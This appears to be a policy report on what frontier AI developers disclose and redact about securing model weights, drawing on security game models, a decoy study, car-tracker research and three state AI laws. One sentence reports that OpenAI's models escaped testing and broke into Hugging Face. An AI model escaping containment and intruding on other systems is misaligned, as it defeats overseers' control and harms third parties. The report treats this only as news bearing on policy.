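| Background checks on staff and contractors | No help, and may put off a planted applicant | Some: an applicant can prepare a cover story | A lot: a group of contractors whom nobody checks |
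| Intrusion monitoring | No help, and may deter | A lot: thresholds show what goes unnoticed | A lot: machines without monitoring |
| Limits on physical access, with site inspections | No help | A lot: the inspection timetable | A lot: an entrance without a guard |
| Red-teaming, or hiring people to attack the company as a test | No help, and may deter | Some: staff may mistake an intruder for a tester | A lot: the results describe ways in |

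The pattern is clear for a control's existence and its gaps, but it varies for its settings. Fernhollow could publish its encryption method and key length without weakening its security, as Kerckhoffs's principle suggests, but publishing its monitoring thresholds would defeat much of the purpose of the monitoring. A rule that allowed or forbade publishing all "technical details" would be wrong for one of these cases.

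The registry is the most unusual of the eight because it protects the weights by keeping the company aware of every copy, but it is also the document a thief would most like to read. Signatories commit to keeping it secure and internal.

Anyone can download Appendix 4, so a thief already knows that a signatory ought to have all eight controls, or something that works as well. The appendix also specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security, keys stored on a dedicated security chip, and a check at least every six months on who may access the weights. A thief who has taken over a forgotten account can infer that it might go unnoticed for up to half a year. This helps the thief, but only slightly, because a company can check more often and needn't say how often it does. The appendix leaves out the details that would help a thief most, such as the registry's entries and the monitoring thresholds.

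### When hiding the weak route works

To illustrate the value of secrecy, suppose a developer can defend only one of two routes to weights worth 100. A thief gets one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.5 on the undefended route and 0.1 on the defended one.

A thief who knows which route is which will take the open one, so the developer's expected loss is

0.5 × 100 = 50.

A thief who has to guess will pick each route half the time, so the expected loss is

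0.5 × (0.5 × 100) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 100) = 25 + 5 = 30.

Secrecy is worth 20 to the developer, which is a lot for something that costs nothing.

But most of the benefit depends on the thief having few attempts. If the thief can try ten times and failing has no consequences, a thief who knows the routes has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who alternates between them has a chance of about 98%. Secrecy now lowers the thief's chance of success by less than 2 percentage points. This is Swire's point about repeated attacks. It also shows why detection is so important, since an alarm that ends the attack after the first failure limits the thief to one attempt and so preserves the benefit of secrecy.

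*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), an economic study of a more general version of this choice, reaches the apparently opposite conclusion that a defender should prefer its allocation of defences to be public. An earlier paper, also titled *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), explains the reasoning without the proofs. In the model, the defender divides its resources among several targets without knowing how much the attacker values each one. The attacker sees the allocation and picks the target with the highest expected payoff, which is its value to the attacker multiplied by the chance of success.

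Bier writes that "transparency can be an ally in strategic defense". A defender that acts openly could choose the same allocation it would have chosen in secret, so it can do no worse. It may do better, because visible defences can steer the attacker towards targets that matter less.

The results differ because the defender in this model can divide its protection as finely as it likes, and the first dollar spent on each target does the most good. The developer with two routes can defend only one. If it could split the same budget evenly, and each half cut the thief's chances by the same proportion, an attempt on either route would succeed with probability of about 0.22. The expected loss would then be about 22, whether or not the thief knew how the routes were defended. So a balanced defence made public is better than defending one route, which has an expected loss of 30 if the choice of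 route is secret and 50 if it is public.

Bier discusses several situations in which the result may not hold, and three of them bear on weights:

- **The defender can't divide the defence.** Airlines keep secret which flights carry air marshals, since there aren't enough marshals for every flight and nobody can put a third of one on each.
- **The attacker doesn't know which target is valuable.** A thief looking for one file among thousands of servers learns something from seeing which servers the company guards most closely.
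- **The attacker likes a challenge.** Some hackers take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, so a boast about security could attract them.

Bier adds that a defender that has protected the wrong things may also prefer to keep quiet. Fernhollow is in that position while the gap in its backup service remains open. It can't fix the gap instantly, and until it does, it is better off if thieves have to guess which route is undefended. Once Fernhollow closes the gap, it no longer has that reason for secrecy.

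### When proving strength works

Secrecy has a drawback that the game with two routes leaves out. The thief in that game always attacks, but a real thief may decide that the attempt isn't worth it. Suppose that an attack costs the thief 20, including the risk of getting caught, and that a successful one gains the thief 100. Suppose also that an attack succeeds with probability 0.1 against the half of developers who are strong and 0.5 against the half who are weak.

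| What the attacker knows | Expected gain before costs | Decision at a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is strong | 10 | Stay away |
| The developer is weak | 50 | Attack |
| Nothing, so the odds are even | 30 | Attack |

If attackers can't tell developers apart, they attack all of them, and a developer with strong security has an expected loss of 10. If it can prove that its security is strong, they leave it alone and it loses nothing. This is a simple version of what Bier gets by adding an attack cost to the model. The attacker then attacks only if the best available target is worth more than that cost, so visible defences can deter attacks as well as divert them to other targets.

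Developers with strong security therefore have a reason to offer proof of it. Once they do, attackers can infer that a developer that stays silent probably has weak security. The probability they assign to that rises from even odds to near certainty, and the expected gain from attacking a silent developer rises from 30 to 50.

This inference depends on attackers believing that a strong developer could have proved its strength cheaply and safely. If the only available proof were a detailed plan of the defences, strong and weak developers would both keep quiet, and attackers would learn nothing from their silence. The same is true if all developers report to a regulator in confidence and none is allowed to publish the result.

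Claiming "our security is excellent" proves nothing, because a weak developer can publish that sentence as easily as a strong one. It should therefore leave an attacker's estimate unchanged at even odds, and the attacker attacks. A statement can deter only if a weak developer could not make it, or could not make it without getting caught. A report from respected outside testers who tried to reach the weights and failed would meet that standard, and it need not give the thief any details at level 4.

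General silence can sometimes protect the weak. With a share *s* of strong developers, the expected gain from attacking one at random is

10*s* + 50(1 − *s*) = 50 − 40*s*.

This falls below the attack cost of 20 when *s* is greater than 0.75. If attackers believe that more than three quarters of developers are strong, they attack none of them, even the weak ones. If the strong developers then proved their security, attackers would know which ones were weak. So openness deters attacks most when developers have a poor reputation for security but some of them are in fact strong.

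Some AI developers can probably show that they are well defended against ordinary criminals. But OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly not well defended against states, and an honest disclosure would show that both are weak against such attackers.

Signals can also encourage attacks rather than deter them. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) modelled a defender that signals its ability to retaliate against a cyberattack when it can't be sure who attacked. In some equilibria the signals deter the attacker, but in another the defender gains by sending signals that lead the attacker to attack more. The model is about retaliation rather than the strength of defences, so this result may not carry over directly to AI developers.

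### Telling attackers about decoys

The games assume that attackers calculate. The best experimental evidence on how skilled hackers react to news of a defence comes from the Tularosa Study, which tested decoys. Decoys are fake computers that a company puts on its network to waste an intruder's time and raise an alarm when touched. The usual view was that they work best if attackers don't know about them.

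Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed data from 123 professional red-teamers, who attack networks with the owners' permission. Each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated company network, which had 50 real computers. The researchers added 50 decoys to about half of the participants' networks. The decoys looked real in a scan, but nobody could break into them. The researchers also told about half of the participants, in a single sentence, that there might be deception on the network. Some of those warned had no decoys on their network.

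The researchers had left a well-known Windows flaw, EternalBlue, open on several machines. They counted the attempts to exploit it on real computers and the break-ins that participants reported, whatever the method.

| Group | Participants | Average EternalBlue alerts on real computers | Average break-ins reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
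| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Participants who faced the decoys reported far fewer break-ins, and all of them set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. Six of them copied valuable files, compared with 13 of those without decoys, but this difference just missed statistical significance.

The comparison most relevant to publication is between the two groups with decoys, only one of which was warned. The warning did not help the attackers. Those who received it aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys on average (3.42 against 1.7) and triggered their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Many seem to have gone looking for the deception, and one wrote of having "wasted a lot of time looking for" it.

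The warning doesn't appear to have spoiled the decoys, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that companies should announce decoys to make them work better. The two groups reported nearly the same number of break-ins. Only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as slower progress, but it could also mean that the warning made people better at avoiding traps. They also compared the groups on many measures and left out pairwise comparisons that weren't significant, so some of the differences they reported may be due to chance.

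There was also no good evidence that a company can get the benefit by bluffing. Among people with no decoys on their network, the warning had no statistically significant effect. A few blamed imaginary traps for their failures, and the researchers suspect that more would have done so on a messier, more realistic network. Their earlier pilot study used a real network, but it had few participants and no control group, as they explained in an article for USENIX.

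The participants had only one day, though half said their normal jobs last a week or more, and they faced no punishment if caught. The decoys were simple. All the attackers were human, and the researchers attribute much of the effect to human habits, such as sticking with an approach because they had already spent time on it. An AI agent might not get frustrated in the same way, or mind checking a hundred machines one by one.

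The warning was also vague, since participants learned that decoys might exist but not which machines were decoys. The researchers therefore tested a statement at level 3 of detail at most. A list of the decoys' addresses would be level 4 and would make the decoys useless.

### Hidden car trackers and advertised ones

Car theft offers evidence about real criminals over several years. Lojack is a radio transmitter that a technician hides inside a car. If someone steals the car, the company switches the transmitter on and the police follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows whether a car has one.

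*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) compared American cities before and after Lojack became available. It found that Lojack was associated with a sharp fall in car theft but no appreciable change in other crime. NBER's summary of the research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack arrived. These figures are total declines, so Lojack may not have caused the whole decline in each city.

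Ayres and Levitt studied cities where only 1.5% to 2% of cars had a tracker, according to *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008). Thieves couldn't tell which ones, so every car became riskier to steal. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional tracker brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost, and that the person who paid for it received less than a tenth of those benefits.

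Under an exclusive agreement, Ford installed Lojack in certain models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to see what happened when thieves knew which cars to avoid. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without Lojack, so 18% of the prevented thefts had moved there.

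That share is uncertain. In the 2008 working paper, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved to neighbouring states. The later figure comes from a revised analysis and is the better one to use, but an estimate that changes this much between versions depends heavily on the method. The later figure also relies on comparing theft before and after the programme, adjusted for local trends, because the researcher couldn't treat the other states as unaffected. The data cover only insured cars.

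Thieves in both countries knew that the trackers existed. If Lojack had kept its whole business secret, the American scheme would have deterred nobody. The protection extended to everyone because thieves in Boston didn't know which cars had trackers. In the decoy experiment, attackers had likewise heard of the defence but didn't know where the decoys were. Fernhollow could do the same with its monitoring by telling the public that it watches for large transfers, without revealing which machines it watches or at what threshold.

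Someone who steals cars for a living will eventually run into a hidden tracker, and other thieves will hear about the arrest. People who try to steal frontier weights have less chance to learn from experience that a defence works, because attempts are rare and companies may not publicise the ones they stop. Deterrence may therefore depend more on what companies say about their defences and can prove.

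### Would thieves go to another laboratory?

If one developer proves that its security is strong, thieves may attack a weaker one instead. The working-paper version of *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* makes this point about barbed wire and deadbolts, which can push burglars towards neighbours who have neither. *Alarming Behavior*, a dissertation on burglar alarms, also found signs that alarmed houses divert burglars to others, though it judged that alarms probably benefit society overall. In Bier's model, too, a defender concerned only with its own assets counts it as a success when an attacker moves on to somebody else's.

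Suppose the deterrence game has two developers, one strong and one weak, and the same numbers as before, with each developer's weights worth 100. The effect of the strong developer proving its strength depends on how many developers the thief can attack.

| | Loss at the strong developer | Loss at the weak developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief can attack one, and has to guess | 5 | 25 | 30 |
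| Thief can attack one, and has seen the proof | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Thief can attack both, and can't tell them apart | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Thief can attack both, and has seen the proof | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If a thief has the resources for only one attempt, the proof steers them to the weak developer. The strong developer saves 5, but the weak one loses another 25, so the world is worse off. If the thief would have attacked both anyway, the proof prevents one attack without adding another. A small criminal group is closer to the thief with one attempt. A state with thousands of hackers has less need to choose because it can attack several developers at once.

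Diversion also depends on whether the thief would accept a substitute. In Mexico, Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves switched to other car models in the states with Lojack. They went to other states for the same Ford models, probably because they had buyers for the parts. A thief who wants any good AI model without safeguards could target several developers, or wait about three months and download a comparable model legally. One who wants a particular company's unreleased model would be more likely to look for another way into that company.

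## What California, New York and Illinois require to be published and allow to be redacted

California, New York and Illinois have very similar rules on what a developer must publish about its weight security and what it may redact. California's law, SB 53, came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its present form in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes the same approach.

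The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

### The duty to publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and comply with it. The framework describes how the company manages catastrophic risk and must cover ten subjects, which are the same in all three laws. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. The framework must therefore address both theft and tampering, whether by hackers or employees.

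None of the three laws defines "unreleased". The word most naturally describes weights that the developer hasn't made available for download, including those of models that customers use over the internet. It could also be read more narrowly to cover only models that the company hasn't launched, which would let a developer stop describing how it protects a model once customers had access. The broader reading is better because all three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to others, and legislators who meant "not yet deployed" could have said so.

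The laws differ in when they start and in how much they ask for:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty to publish a framework begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
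| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A developer could probably describe its approach with level 2 detail, in a sentence such as Fernhollow's "No single person can copy the weights". New York's wording points to level 3, because it is hard for a company to describe in detail how it handles theft without naming any controls. Nothing in any of the laws suggests that a developer has to reach level 4 and publish locations or alarm settings.

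According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), New York Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a near copy of California's law, and legislators got "approach" changed to "handle" and "detail" added. A court would normally assume that these changes were meant to have an effect. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster tells its clients in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two laws mandate identical frameworks. If developers take the same view, they will publish one framework for every state and write it to California's standard, at least until New York objects.

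California has not settled how much detail frameworks should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists this among the choices the state makes at the start of implementation.

Developers must also review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A thief can then compare the two versions. If Fernhollow adds hardware keys to its framework in June, readers may guess that some staff didn't have them in May, but by June that is of little use. A control that disappears from the framework is more useful to a thief, because the company may be weaker now than it was before.

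### What the redaction clause allows

The redaction clause is almost word for word the same in all three laws. A developer may redact the documents it must publish when "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redactions in the published version and keep the removed text for five years.

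The cybersecurity ground for redaction will usually be the relevant one for weight security, while the trade secrets ground protects a company from its competitors. None of the three laws defines a trade secret, but New York's original 2025 text defined one as information that is valuable because other people don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A monitoring system that Fernhollow designed itself might qualify, but the fact that its staff log in with hardware keys would not.

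Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted ground for redaction. Neither is keeping a promise to a supplier, because a contract is not a federal or state law. If Fernhollow has agreed not to name the maker of its backup software, it needs another ground for leaving the name out.

The laws don't define "necessary" either, and a great deal depends on how it is read. On a lenient reading, Fernhollow could remove any passage that would help a thief a little. On a strict one, it could remove a passage only if publishing it would do real harm and no milder edit, such as replacing a number with "a large amount", would prevent that. Under either reading, a redaction hardly seems necessary when the same facts are easy to find elsewhere, since removing them protects nothing. The second premise of the roadmap argument, that attackers learn something they couldn't have learned as easily elsewhere, therefore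 becomes a legal question about each passage. RAND's two tests for maps, whether the information is useful and whether it is available elsewhere, would be a sensible way to answer it.

A developer must describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This limit is reasonable, because a full description could reveal the weakness the redaction was meant to hide, such as a backup service with no alarm. But the clause sets no minimum, so a developer could argue in an extreme case that even admitting to a redaction would tip off an attacker.

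The five-year period makes more sense as a rule for preserving evidence than for protecting secrets, since most of these secrets probably stop being useful to a thief sooner. If someone steals Fernhollow's weights in 2028, investigators can compare what the company knew in 2027 with what it published.

### Leaving things out instead of blacking them out

The clause applies to text that a developer has written into a document and then removed, so a developer that never writes the sensitive passage doesn't have to justify leaving it out, publish a notice or keep anything for five years.

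One argument against doing this is that all three laws define a framework as the company's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which suggests that it should contain the protocols themselves and not just a summary. But a framework can easily be a summary if it only has to describe how a developer "approaches" a subject. New York's requirement of a description "in detail" makes omissions harder to defend.

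Developers also have a legal reason to be vague. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law, so each specific commitment adds a way to break it. Suppose Fernhollow's framework states that two employees must approve any access to the weights, and one engineer gets in alone during an outage. Fernhollow has then broken the law, but it probably wouldn't have if the framework had stated only that the company "strictly limits access". Fernhollow's lawyers may therefore want to remove the level 3 sentence, and the company can claim that it did so to protect against hackers.

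### What SB 53 lost in drafting

Earlier versions of SB 53 required developers to publish more. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, describes a bill under which developers had to publish a safety and security protocol "in specific detail", covering both their cybersecurity practices and how they secured unreleased weights. Of these two, the law as passed kept only the practices that secure unreleased weights.

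The July version of the bill already had the redaction clause, with the same grounds and the same five-year period. The clause made more sense then, because the bill would have required developers to write down the specifics and let them remove the dangerous ones. Legislators later weakened the requirement for specifics but left the redaction clause unchanged.

The July amendments also added annual independent audits from 2030, with a summary for the Attorney General. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which marks the changes between versions, shows that legislators removed the audits first. In the next round of amendments, they replaced the protocol with a "frontier AI framework" and dropped the phrase "specific detail".

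In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a second analysis that the changes were made to "address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped the audits, simplified the disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public assessments of the risks from models used inside the company with confidential summaries to the state. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, while Anthropic supported it.

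The analysis doesn't mention the risk of theft as a reason for removing "specific detail". That would have been an odd reason, since the redaction clause already addressed that risk. Cost and liability are likelier reasons, though the analysis doesn't mention them either.

### Who decides, and who can object

The developer decides what to redact and doesn't need anyone's approval before publication. In all three states, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the laws cover.

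Customers, journalists and rival companies can complain to the Attorney General, but they can't enforce the laws themselves. New York and Illinois specify that their laws create no private right to sue. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but the law doesn't expressly exclude a private right to sue. Someone might therefore try to challenge a redaction there under another law, but they would have to show that the redaction injured them, which would be difficult.

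An Attorney General also needs a reason to investigate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Redactions are especially hard to police this way, because reporters can compare a company's conduct only with the promises they can read.

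That leaves employees who know what was redacted. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the law. These incidents include theft of weights that leads to death or injury, so the protection probably covers Fernhollow's security team. It would not cover the outside testers who found the gap in the backup service, because California's legislators removed contractors from the bill and the Illinois law also refers only to employees. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's law has no whistleblower section.

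All three laws also limit redaction by forbidding a large frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework. Fernhollow may remove a sentence, but the remaining sentences and the notice explaining the removal must still be true. If Fernhollow cuts an embarrassing audit result and describes it as "server settings", the notice may break the law. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

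As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no official guidance on what "necessary" means and no court case about a redaction. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to prepare documentation for "justifiable redactions" and to have a system for keeping the full versions. That is sound advice, but it does not specify which redactions are justifiable.

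The laws may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted it strengthened after the company's models escaped testing and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. By contrast, an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, which considers the laws of New York and California prime targets. If a challenge succeeded, the duty to publish could disappear along with the redaction clause. If Congress instead copied SB 53, it would presumably copy the redaction clause too.

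### Whether the state ever sees the removed text

The redaction clause covers only what the public reads. It doesn't require developers to send the removed text to a regulator, so Fernhollow can keep its alarm threshold private unless another part of the law requires disclosure. Developers do confidentially send the states reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but neither is a copy of the unredacted framework.

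The Attorney General could get the text by suing, since each side in a lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other. A judge can read sensitive documents in private. Because of the five-year rule, the text should still exist to be handed over.

An Attorney General may not have to go that far. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, subpoena records when they investigate violations of laws they are responsible for. New York's Attorney General can issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent illegality, and Illinois's can demand documents in consumer fraud investigations. None of the AI laws mentions these powers, and those in New York and Illinois are less suited to a single excessive redaction than California's, so a developer might resist. All three powers are also meant for investigating suspected violations,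 so an official who only wants to know how well Fernhollow protects its weights would have trouble using them.

New York, unlike the other states, could require every large developer to submit its complete, unredacted framework, even without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. Its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets that office write rules, including rules on "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the Office". The law doesn't specify whether "frameworks" means the full versions, so a developer might argue that it need only send what is already on its website. But a rule that collected only public documents would serve little purpose, which is a fair reason to read the power more broadly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, and that the California agency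 responsible for SB 53 has no comparable rulemaking power.

In Illinois, independent auditors will see the unredacted framework from 2028, but the state will receive a redacted copy of their report.

### The access that New York gave up

Both houses of New York's legislature passed a simpler arrangement in June 2025, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) contains the text. The bill required developers to publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions" and send the redacted copies to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. If either asked to see a protocol, the developer had to show it "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law".

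Officials could have read a different version from the one published, without a lawsuit or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The protocol would also have had to describe protections that "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". The present law has no equivalent requirement, so a developer can comply with it by accurately describing poor security.

The 2025 text was stricter in other ways. It forbade knowingly making materially misleading omissions as well as statements, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But it didn't require developers to explain their redactions to the public.

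Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law so, read literally, it was in force for about a week in March before the rewrite moved the start to January 2027.

Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote this message and report that technology companies had pressed their views aggressively. Industry pressure doesn't fully explain the changes, though. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said the changes went further than the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had requested, and that the lobby preferred some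 of the original wording to California's.

None of these accounts mentions the access provision. It was one of the more specific parts of the bill, so Hochul's complaint about specificity doesn't fit it well. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the governor's draft replaced the original text with a near copy of SB 53. Unredacted access was most likely dropped because California's law didn't have it, not because anyone had shown that the state would leak what it read. Its removal is therefore poor evidence that such access is a bad idea.

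Illinois legislators also had a much looser alternative before them, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). It would protect developers from liability for catastrophic harm that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and followed it. The protocol would only need to contain a "high-level summary" of how the developer secures its weights. The developer could remove "proprietary information" even from that summary, and the term could cover almost anything a company considers its own.

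| | The three laws as they stand | New York's 2025 text | Illinois bill SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus "proprietary information" |
| Security | The developer's cybersecurity | No separate ground | "Model security and integrity" |
| Public safety | Yes | Yes, for risks the developer can reasonably predict | No |
| National security | Yes | No separate ground | No |
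| Employees' or customers' privacy | No separate ground | Yes | No |
| Other laws that require secrecy | Yes | Yes | No separate ground |
| Must the developer explain the redaction? | Yes, as far as its reasons permit | No | No |
| Must it keep the removed text? | For five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | No |
| Can officials read the removed text just by asking? | No | Yes, except where federal law forbids it | No |

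New York's 2025 text did not list cybersecurity as a ground for redaction, but that probably mattered less than it seems. Weights that could help someone build a weapon affect public safety, so Fernhollow could have redacted its alarm threshold on public safety grounds.

Under SB 3444, a developer earns protection from liability by publishing its protocol, so a victim who sued after a disaster could argue that the developer had redacted too much to qualify. A private person could then challenge a redaction in court, which the three laws make very difficult. But this could happen only after a disaster.

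### Redacting Fernhollow's five sentences

Suppose Fernhollow puts all five of its sentences into a draft framework and then applies the clause on a fairly strict reading of "necessary".

| Level of detail | What the public would read | Ground | Published notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole sentence | None that clearly applies | None |
| 2 | The whole sentence | None | None |
| 3 | The whole sentence | None | None |
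| 4 | "The weights sit in █████ at our █████ site, where an alarm sounds if more than █████ leave in a day." | Cybersecurity | "We have removed the location of the weights and an alarm setting, because they would help an intruder avoid detection." |
| 5 | Nothing, until Fernhollow closes the gap | Cybersecurity | "We have removed details of security testing, because they could help an attacker." |

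The level 3 sentence stays unredacted because a thief would expect all three controls. If it named the product that limits outbound traffic, Fernhollow could reasonably redact the name, since a thief could practise on a copy of the product.

At level 4, Fernhollow removes three details and leaves the rest of the sentence. The public still learns that an alarm exists, which may deter some thieves. Blacking out the whole sentence would be easier for Fernhollow's lawyers, but it is hard to call that necessary when removing three details gives the same protection.

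In the level 1 sentence, Fernhollow admits that its security isn't meant to stop a foreign intelligence service. Fernhollow has some basis for claiming that hiding this admission protects national security, but after the press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic, it would hardly surprise a foreign service. Redacting only part of the sentence wouldn't help either, because most readers would guess the rest if they saw "Our security is meant to stop criminal groups and lone employees" followed by a black bar and the words "national security". A developer that didn't want to make this admission would leave it out of the draft.

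The same is true of the level 5 sentence. A framework has to describe practices, and none of the ten listed subjects clearly requires the results of a particular break-in test. Fernhollow would need the redaction clause only if it had chosen to include those results in its framework.

### When the black bar hides a weakness

Suppose it has. Removing the level 5 sentence is easy to justify, because publishing it would mainly help thieves. But the level 2 sentence remains: "No single person can copy the weights, and we detect attempts to move them out of our network." Fernhollow knows this isn't true, because its own testers moved 60 gigabytes out through a service that the alarm doesn't cover.

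The two sentences were accurate together, but without the second, the first is misleading. The omission is probably material, since anyone judging the risk of theft would want to know what was removed. The good-faith exception is unlikely to help Fernhollow, which has had the test results since March. Fernhollow might reply that the statement was reasonable because the truth would have helped thieves, but it could have written, "We detect most attempts to move the weights out of our network, and we are extending our monitoring." A thief would learn from this that some route is unmonitored but would still have to find it.

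Fernhollow could also delete the claim about detection. The three laws forbid misleading statements but, unlike New York's 2025 text, don't mention omissions. Leaving something out can still make the remaining text misleading, but a framework that never mentions detection creates no false impression of it. California and Illinois would have difficulty objecting, though New York could at least ask whether such a framework describes "in detail" how the company handles theft. The ban on misleading statements therefore works well against false reassurance, but a cautious lawyer may respond to it by publishing less.

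The problem gets worse over time, because a redaction has to be necessary and the ground for secrecy lasts as long as the weakness does. Once Fernhollow has closed the gap, publishing the old test result is much less dangerous, so the company should struggle to justify the redaction when it publishes its framework again at the next annual review. But if it decides that extending the alarm costs too much and leaves the gap open for three years, publication would help a thief just as much in the third year as in the first.

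For the same reason, a developer with many security gaps can justify more redactions than one with few. Readers can't identify the weaker developer by counting redactions, because a well-defended one may have many alarm settings to hide. A notice that read "we have removed details of our monitoring" would be accurate whether the removed text described an alarm's threshold or the lack of an alarm.

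## What developers publish and withhold about weight security

Before any law required it, some developers described how they protect their model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and lists model weight security among their common elements. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did not score the policies. Several companies, including Anthropic and Meta, have since replaced the versions METR used.

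Developers therefore normally publish a passage on weight security, but these passages vary widely in how much a thief or a customer could learn from them. Those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta show much of the range.

### From one sentence to ten controls

OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. The document is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU code. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from April 2026 and replaces a version from 2025.

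Anthropic discusses weight security in several documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's AI safety law on 19 December 2025, before any other major AI company had set out its plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said when announcing the framework that it covers the protection of weights. The company also publishes long Risk Reports under its voluntary policy. These reports list ten controls.

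| Document | Its words on weights | Level of detail | Attackers it is meant to stop | Attackers it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Risk Report*, February 2026 | "Requires a second employee to approve access requests for model weights" | 3, with one setting at 4 | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies, unsophisticated insiders | States with novel attacks, about ten groups with state-level resources, insiders with access to systems that process weights |
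| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | "protected through encryption (at rest and in transit), continuous monitoring, and access controls" | 3 | Insiders; names no outside attackers | Names none |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, April 2026 | "a baseline of controls to protect model weights from exfiltration or tampering" | 2 | "internal and external threat actors" | Names none |

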